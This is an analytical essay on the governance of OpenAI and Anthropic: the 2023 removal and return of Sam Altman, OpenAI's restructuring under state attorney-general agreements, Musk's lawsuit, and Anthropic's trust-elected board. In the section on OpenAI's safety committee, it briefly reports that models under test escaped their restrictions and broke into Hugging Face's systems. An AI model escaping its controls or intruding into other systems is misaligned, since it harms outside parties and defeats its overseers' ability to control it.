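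Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, which he described as making suggestions.

### What each group could do

| Group | Legal power | Threat | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and choose new directors | Keep Altman out even if the staff left | Their seats, and the charity's control over OpenAI's work |
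| Altman and Brockman | None over the board after their removal | Continue the work at Microsoft or a new company | The company they had helped found, and Brockman's shares |
| Murati | Run the company and hire people while she was interim chief executive | Leave with the rest of the staff | Her job and shares |
| Employees | Resign | Move to Microsoft together | Their jobs and shares |
| Microsoft | Enforce its contracts with OpenAI | Hire the entire staff | Its investment, and access to future models |
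| Other investors | None over the charity's board | Support Altman elsewhere | Their investments |

The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The sale would have made many employees rich, and a crisis could have lowered the price or stopped the sale.

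Microsoft might have compensated employees for their OpenAI equity. While Microsoft was discussing hiring them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Heath found the figures in a text exchange among Lightcap, Altman and Nadella. They suggest that employees could have hoped to leave without losing all the value of their equity, though they don't prove that Microsoft would have paid the full amount.

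Nadella also risked losing OpenAI's staff to another company. He testified that people leaving OpenAI had started talking about founding a new company, which could have become a competitor. He wanted to "hang onto the band", whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Salesforce was also making offers to OpenAI's researchers (Search Engine Journal, 2023).

Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI. It supplied the computers, and according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, its 2023 contract with OpenAI gave it rights to all intellectual property that OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except AGI. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he had been trying to reassure customers. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that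 year, took the remark to mean that Microsoft had complete control, and found it "terrifying".

OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charitable mission, so they had more reason than a commercial board to accept the company's collapse. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as he didn't control AGI. But Microsoft's offer meant the staff could continue their work under Altman at a company the charity didn't control. Letting OpenAI fail would then have destroyed the directors' influence over the technology without stopping its development.

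Until the end, only the directors could lawfully reinstate Altman, because the charity had no shareholders who could replace its board. The staff and Microsoft could have emptied OpenAI, but they needed the directors' votes to restore it. This probably helps explain why the directors obtained some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to their board seats. Altman rejoined the board the following March, after an outside review that supported his leadership.

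### Whose change of sides decided it

Sutskever's defection was the most dramatic, since he had pushed for the dismissal and told Altman of it himself. But it didn't change the legal position. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the three independent directors still had a majority without Sutskever.

When Sutskever signed the petition, the other directors lost their only ally with standing among the researchers. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. Scott asked, "For real this time?" She said she thought so because Sutskever had signed.

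But by then Microsoft had made its offer and most of the staff were threatening to leave. Sutskever testified that these events changed his mind (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*). His defection probably hastened that return, which was already likely.

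Murati's reversal came earlier and did more damage. The directors were relying on her to run OpenAI and reassure staff and Microsoft. She had also supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had discussed removing him with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If she had told her colleagues that she shared the board's concerns, they would have heard an explanation from an executive they worked with every day.

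Murati told the directors that she didn't want to remain interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was the one who could do that. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati had waited to see how things would turn out, without realising that her own position would determine the outcome.

Murati disagrees that she was passive. She said in June 2026 that she had known what to do at each stage, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, so even by her own account her actions that weekend were decisive. She had testified that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that she still believed Altman said contradictory things to different people (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She could consistently believe both that Altman managed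 badly and that dismissing him this way would ruin the company.

Still, Murati didn't cause the revolt alone. Brockman resigned without waiting for her, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman's return. If she had backed the board, some employees would have left anyway. The employees were OpenAI's essential supporters, and Murati was probably the person best placed to persuade enough of them to stay.

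Brockman and Sutskever had once underestimated this kind of power. In a 2017 exchange included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, during negotiations over control of OpenAI, Musk told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. In November 2023, Brockman left, Sutskever threatened to leave, and the board gave way within days.

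### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith.

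WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Neither finding settles whether the directors were right to dismiss him, because boards often lawfully dismiss chief executives they aren't obliged to dismiss.

The review was more critical of how the directors had removed Altman. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever similarly said in evidence that he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way", and that he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

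The review warrants some caution. OpenAI released only a summary, and Zilis testified that she worried the public had never learned what really happened. The committee belonged to a board that had taken office as part of the deal to reinstate Altman. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever, who had less reason than most to defend the new board, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on Taylor's or Summers's independence. However, testimony from the trial largely supports the review's main findings about trust and poor preparation.

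### Four explanations for the board's defeat

Money is an obvious explanation for why the board's legal power wasn't effective. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls suppliers and employees with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they push AI companies towards profit even when shareholders have little power. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. The charity was designed to resist investors who might demand profit over safety, but its employees had acquired similar financial interests.

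Money explains Sutskever's behaviour less well than other people's. He owned about $4 billion in vested shares and may have been OpenAI's largest individual shareholder, yet he led the effort to dismiss Altman. He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity. He may still have had a financial motive for changing his mind later, but it would be strange for someone so concerned about his shares to start the crisis.

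A better-prepared board could have reduced the financial pressure by waiting until employees had sold shares, or by persuading the buyers to promise to go ahead under a new chief executive. But employees would have kept other shares, whose value depended partly on Altman's ability to raise money. The directors would have had to convince them that someone else could raise it too.

Some employees were loyal to Altman personally. He had led the company through the release of ChatGPT, and many of them publicly supported his return before Microsoft offered them jobs. However, the letter doesn't show how many signed out of loyalty. Murati and Sutskever both signed it despite serious complaints about him, and employees who privately agreed with the board may have found it awkward to refuse when nearly all their colleagues were signing.

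No preparation would have won over Altman's most loyal supporters, but the board only needed enough people to keep the company running. It could have spoken to a few senior researchers beforehand and chosen a successor who would publicly defend the decision. It could also have planned for Brockman's resignation, which was hardly surprising after the board removed him as chairman and dismissed his closest colleague.

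Fear of collapse can explain why even Altman's critics wanted him back. Each employee had to guess what the others would do. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if all her colleagues stay, and its value falls in proportion to the share of them who leave. If her best alternative is worth 3, she will stay as long as she expects more than 30 percent of them to stay. If Microsoft offers her a job worth 6, she will stay only if she expects more than 60 percent to stay. An offer like this makes a company more fragile even if every employee would prefer things to go back to normal.

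Employees could then see from the letter what their colleagues were likely to do. Signing it also carried fairly little risk, because nobody would have to leave if the board gave in. About 90 percent of the staff signed, but that doesn't mean 90 percent would have gone to Microsoft. Murati, Sutskever and Altman all said later that OpenAI had been in danger of destruction. All three had a reason to say so, since it justified what they had done, and the board gave in before anyone could find out whether they were right. But the danger didn't need to be certain, as long as employees believed that enough of their colleagues would leave.

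Preparation would have helped most with this fear. On the first day, Microsoft publicly supported Murati, and most employees had not yet threatened to leave. If Murati had firmly supported the dismissal and Microsoft had promised to keep working with her, many employees might have concluded that the company would survive, which would have given them a good reason to stay. Microsoft's first statement suggests that this was possible, but only briefly.

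The directors made all of this harder by refusing to explain themselves. They didn't give the staff an example of what Altman had done. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about it, and Shear, whom the directors had chosen, had to threaten to resign to get evidence. Their silence made it easy to suspect that they had no good reason, or were hiding a bad one.

The directors may have thought that they couldn't say much. Sutskever later criticised the legal advice they had received. Their evidence was also hard to present, because it consisted of many incidents rather than one obvious offence, and much of it came from Murati, who wasn't willing to support them publicly. Sutskever had passed on some of her claims without checking them with the other people involved, and he testified that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the directors had published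 his memo, Altman could have challenged these claims immediately.

An independent investigation before the dismissal could have given the board firmer evidence and Altman a chance to respond, but it would also have revealed the plan to dismiss him. The directors feared that he would use the time to stop them, and they had seen him and Brockman try to get a director who had been critical to leave. Consulting Microsoft carried a similar risk, because Nadella was in close contact with Altman and might have warned him.

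The board would probably have had a reasonable chance of keeping Altman out if it had first secured Murati's public support, checked its evidence and prepared an explanation, all of which it could have done before telling Microsoft. But these steps would have taken time, and the four directors had no votes to spare and couldn't be sure they would still have a majority when they finished. Even with this preparation, the board might have lost if Microsoft had then made the same offer.

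### The role of safety

The review's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal seems hard to reconcile with McCauley's evidence. She agreed that each of the six incidents she was asked about had contributed to the board's decision. Four concerned products, one was Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, and one was his false claim about what she had said about Toner.

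McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. She said he had also not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review, or told them in advance about the release of ChatGPT. He had also claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety review. The directors had seen screenshots that contradicted him.

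These accounts are compatible if the directors were worried mainly about whether they could believe Altman. They could object to being misled about GPT-4 Turbo's review without thinking the model was dangerous. Part-time directors depend on executives to tell them what the company is building and how it has tested its products. McCauley told the court that the board's main way of overseeing the business was "being called into question", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

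Some of the evidence about safety was weak. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on what Murati told him. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy, and that he felt bad about his "misunderstandings" with the board.

The directors never ordered OpenAI to delay or withdraw a model, so the crisis doesn't show whether the staff or Microsoft would have resisted such an order. Employees who rejected an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a delay if the board had shown them alarming test results. They might also have opposed it, since a long delay could have reduced the value of their shares and helped OpenAI's competitors. The crisis does show that the directors couldn't rely on dismissal to enforce their decisions,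 even though their charter put the mission above profit and the independent directors held no shares.

Employees who cared about safety could still have reason to sign the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, wanted to save the company partly for the sake of safety. She testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner, by contrast, believed that the mission could justify destroying OpenAI. Her position would have been stronger if closing the company had meant that its researchers stopped working on the technology. But Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so Campbell had good reason to think they would continue elsewhere.

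## Removal by a charity under state supervision at OpenAI since 2025

The charity whose board dismissed Altman in 2023 still controls OpenAI, but less directly. Since October 28, 2025, the business has had its own board, which the charity appoints, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have had written promises about how this arrangement will work.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control. A new PBC would run the business, while the charity would make grants for health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans, and she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change them. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this pressure with keeping the charity in charge (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

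### Who owns OpenAI and who chooses its directors

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. Any shares issued since will have reduced these percentages, but the Foundation still owned about a quarter in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Altman reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, he has no block of votes to defend his job with.

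The Foundation's control comes from its special class of stock, called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors, but only the "power" to remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

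Shareholders would find this power hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders had 74 percent of the votes at closing and needed almost 67 percent to remove a director, so Microsoft alone could have blocked a removal. Even with Microsoft's support, a removal would have needed about 84 percent of the remaining non-Foundation votes. Shareholders can use this power to punish a director who puts the mission ahead of their returns, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

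OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus, according to *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (PYMNTS, 2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). A month later Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, partly because of remaining safety work, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

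A stock market listing need not weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors, since new shareholders would not get the Class N stock that carries this right. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up that stock. In a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

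### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI signed the memorandum with California, while Delaware set out similar conditions in a Statement of No Objection. The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee can require the company to add safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

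The extent of these powers is unclear. The committee's authority rests on a board resolution from September 2024, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The company also hasn't explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security".

Both agreements mention halting a release, but neither expressly mentions halting the training or internal use of a model, where some of the danger arises. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power that applied only to releases could not have prevented this. The committee's approval right might be broad enough to cover such tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without seeing the contract.

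Under another condition, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, rather than balancing interests as other PBC directors do. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If dismissing a chief executive for misleading the board about safety counts as a safety decision, the directors would have to ignore any effect on the share price.

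This rule governs directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely verify. A director who wants to release a model quickly can usually find an argument for doing so in the mission. The OpenAI Charter lists technical leadership as a principle, so a director could sincerely believe that falling behind competitors would be bad for humanity. The rule would be more useful against a director who had written in an email that a delay would cost too much.

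OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general about changes to the structure. The Foundation has to give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- the relocation of either headquarters out of California

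California can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, California can sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both states also made their approval depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it. The Foundation owns enough of the company to sue over its public benefit duties, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves.

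### Whether the attorneys general belong to the winning coalition

The attorneys general have no vote on who runs OpenAI. The directors could dismiss Altman without permission from either state. If they kept him after a serious safety failure, an attorney general who wanted him out would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty by leaving the company's board in place. That would be difficult because directors have wide discretion. A judge could easily conclude, as WilmerHale did about the 2023 crisis, that the directors were free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to.

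The attorneys general are therefore outside the winning coalition for Altman's job, but they have more influence over the rules for choosing that coalition. They came close to being veto players in 2025, when OpenAI gave up its original plan in order to get their assurance that they would not oppose the restructuring. They now have a right to 21 days' notice of a change, but no right to refuse it. They can use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but a judge would decide whether the change could go ahead.

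How much this threat worries OpenAI depends on whether the officials would carry it out. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But California wants OpenAI to stay. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first promise is to keep both headquarters in California. Voters elect both attorneys general, and a future one could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum, since ending it requires only the written consent of both sides.

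The attorneys general do not vote on dismissals, but they can still affect how directors vote. A Foundation director who expects questions from Bonta's office has a reason to ask for evidence about a dangerous model and to keep a record of the answer. After a serious enough incident, that director might find it safer to support a dismissal than to explain why the board did nothing.

### How independent the Foundation is

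To act against the company's leaders, the Foundation's directors would have to disagree with the company's board, and most of them sit on that board. Nine people serve on both boards. They include Altman, Bret Taylor, who chairs both, and Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Two more, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are major OpenAI customers.

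OpenAI's claim that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" has some merit. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that outsiders appointed to protect the public may give in to people who control the money, computers or knowledge the company needs, or may know too little to recognise a risk. Foundation directors who never attended the company's board meetings would be more likely to miss a risk.

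But directors can be well informed without a vote at the company. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and owes no duty to the shareholders. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and committees as an observer, and he must receive whatever safety information the company's directors get. His main weakness is that if executives keep something from the company's board, as the directors believed Altman had done before 2023, Kolter may not hear of it either.

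The attorneys general required a second director like Kolter within a year. In September 2026, shortly before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and was one of the candidates the board had failed to agree on in 2023. He joined the safety committee and became an observer at the company. His appointment met Delaware's condition that two directors serve only on the Foundation's board. California's memorandum refers to "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could suggest that an existing director should have left the company's board. Because OpenAI brought in someone new instead, nine people still serve on both boards.

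Christiano seems unlikely to approve whatever the company wants. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15 percent within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He also said he held no OpenAI shares. But one reader argued that links to OpenAI had led safety researchers to compromise their integrity. Others asked why Christiano had never mentioned that he signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company, and he replied with a detailed explanation.

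The Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so if delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. By comparison, it said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could encourage the Foundation to favour speed.

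A director could argue that this money serves the mission, because the Foundation will spend it on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The rule on safety decisions makes that argument harder to use, because it forbids the company's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders. The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid disasters that would ruin OpenAI, but the worst disasters would do far more harm to the public than to the company's owners.

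The Foundation may also lack the people to supervise a company of this size. The committee's members work part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had not yet appointed its own chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But the memorandum obliges the company to provide reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two boards disagree, so the Foundation could obtain more staff if the committee needs them.

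Ellen Aprill, a charity law expert at UCLA, considers the settlement better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have limited the charity mostly to handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

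OpenAI's view is much more favourable. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI described its arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It argues that the company can now raise the money it needs, while the Foundation keeps control and becomes richer as the company grows. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

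Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That now looks too strong, since Kolter has testified that the safety committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But asking for a delay is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, and the Foundation has not shown that it would dismiss one. Aprill's more cautious view fits the evidence better. The Foundation has real powers and two directors with good reason to use them, but its other nine directors also have duties to the company.

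### Musk's attempt to change control through the courts

Musk had no seat on either board when he tried to remove OpenAI's leaders. He had donated $38 million to the charity in its early years, and in 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI.

In April 2026, weeks before the trial, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms*, 2026). OpenAI objected that he had changed his demands too late (Perlman, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*, 2026).

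If Musk had won all of this, a federal judge could have removed Altman without the support of any director or of a winning coalition inside OpenAI. Musk would have had to show that his donations came with legally binding conditions, that Altman and Brockman had broken them, and that he had sued in time.

On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, not the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and that the charity's stake had made it one of the best-funded in the world, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk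 Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury didn't have to decide either argument.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested he would struggle because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). A successful appeal would probably lead to another hearing rather than an immediate change of leadership.

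The attorneys general are better placed than a donor to bring a case like this. They don't have to show that a particular gift created a trust, because they represent the people the charity is supposed to benefit. They also have regular meetings with OpenAI and a signed agreement to enforce. But they accepted the restructuring that Musk wanted to reverse, and would probably need evidence of a later breach before trying to undo it.

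### Who could dismiss Altman today

The trial also produced evidence about OpenAI's rules for dismissing its chief executive. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees. In 2023, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The item's source is David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

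According to Drecksler, Schizer said that Altman needed only two allies to keep his job on a board with seven voting directors. That would be correct if the rule required two-thirds of the whole board and Altman could vote for himself. If only the six non-employees counted, he would have needed three. Since Vélez and Vince joined, the company's board has had nine directors, eight of them non-employees. On either reading, it now takes six votes to dismiss Altman, and he needs three allies to stay.

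The Foundation offers another way to remove him. Its eleven directors are the nine who sit on both boards, plus Kolter and Christiano. If the Foundation follows Delaware's default rules and everyone attends, six votes are enough for a decision.

Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four of the shared directors want Altman to go, while the other four support him. A vote to dismiss him on the company's board would fail, with only four of the six votes it needs. But his opponents would have six votes on the Foundation's board, enough to replace two of his supporters on the company's board with people who agree with them. The new board could then dismiss him.

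Legally, then, any six of the ten Foundation directors other than Altman can remove him. The two-thirds rule makes this slower and more unpleasant, because some directors may have to remove colleagues from the company's board and then keep working with them at the Foundation. It also makes secrecy harder, because Altman sits on both boards and would normally hear about a meeting to replace the company's directors. Neither Microsoft nor the attorneys general would have to agree, although Delaware expects advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing much of the board.

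Several groups could try to reverse the decision afterwards.

| Who might undo a dismissal | How | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's board | Appoint company directors who would bring Altman back | It needs six of eleven votes |
| Other shareholders | Remove up to three of the company's nine directors in a year | They need two-thirds of the votes, and the Foundation chooses the replacements |
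| The attorneys general | Sue the Foundation's directors | They must convince a judge that the dismissal breached the directors' duty |
| Altman | Ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to declare the dismissal invalid | The directors must have broken the law, the charter or the bylaws |
| Employees and Microsoft | Threaten to leave or withdraw support, as in 2023 | They have to act together, and the directors have to give in |

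A dismissal would be legally safest if six of the shared directors voted for it at the company, because the same six would have a majority at the Foundation. But as in 2023, they would have no votes to spare. If one of them changed sides under pressure from staff or investors, five directors would still support the dismissal and four, including Altman, would oppose it. Altman would then need the votes of both Kolter and Christiano to get his job back.

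## Removal power split between trustees, founders and employees at Anthropic

Anthropic divides the choice of its directors among three groups, whereas the OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI's business. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a company owned by seven founders decides who gets the other three seats, and employees can sometimes vote on a director whose seat would otherwise depend on the trust alone. Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, so his job depends on how these groups use their votes.

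### The trust's first years

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. The company then had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and in 2023 it presented the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic's announcement of the trust argued that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the general public can't charge it for the risks it creates. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider the public's interests but gave them no incentive to do so, because they still answered only to shareholders. Directors who owed their seats to trustees without shares would have that incentive. The trust could, for example, make sure executives had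 reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business decisions.

The trust gained its power in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had all advised Anthropic on the design. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said this would take no more than four years. The delay gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in an untried design, but also left the founders and investors in control of the board while the company grew into a leading developer.

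By 2026, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust. In April, Anthropic announced that the trust had filled the last of its four seats by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving its directors a majority. A few weeks later, in May, another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trustees had not replaced him by early October, so their directors held three of the six occupied seats.

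### How trustees join and leave

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees in office have elected new ones to one-year terms. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues say that the short terms make trustees accountable to their peers. But short terms also make it easy for the majority to drop a trustee who disagrees with them. Amodei, the chief executive, can comment on candidates who may later decide whether he keeps his job, but the trustees don't have to follow his advice.

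Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he led. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both came from charities, have also left. Anthropic later announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, had joined, but by October 2026 he was no longer a trustee.

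According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), three others were serving with Shah that month: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. The fifth seat was empty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports him, since none of the four trustees in October had a background in AI safety research comparable to Christiano's. Fontaine and Stubbs know about national security, which matters if a foreign government might steal a model, and Bernanke has managed a crisis in which experts disagreed. But if executives and safety researchers disputed the results of a test, the trustees would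 probably need someone else to explain who was right.

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. A trustee worried about safety could use that commentary to warn the public without removing anyone.

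### Whether shareholders can override the trust

The trust's designers also worried that the trustees might misuse their power, so they included what Anthropic called a "failsafe", which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would increase as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have had more time to find problems and undoing the trust would have greater consequences.

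Anthropic didn't publish the voting thresholds for the failsafe. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter with two alternative thresholds and suggests that these may be the failsafe's. The first was 85 percent of all general votes, excluding the trust's, so a few large investors could have blocked a change under it. The second required 75 percent of the votes of most investors' preferred stock, half of the stock from the first funding round, and support from the founders.

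By October 2026, the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. They could convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. If there was still a way to override the trust, it had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, criticised this secrecy while Anthropic was already seeking investors. Four days later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), the company filed the trust's and founders' agreements with its prospectus.

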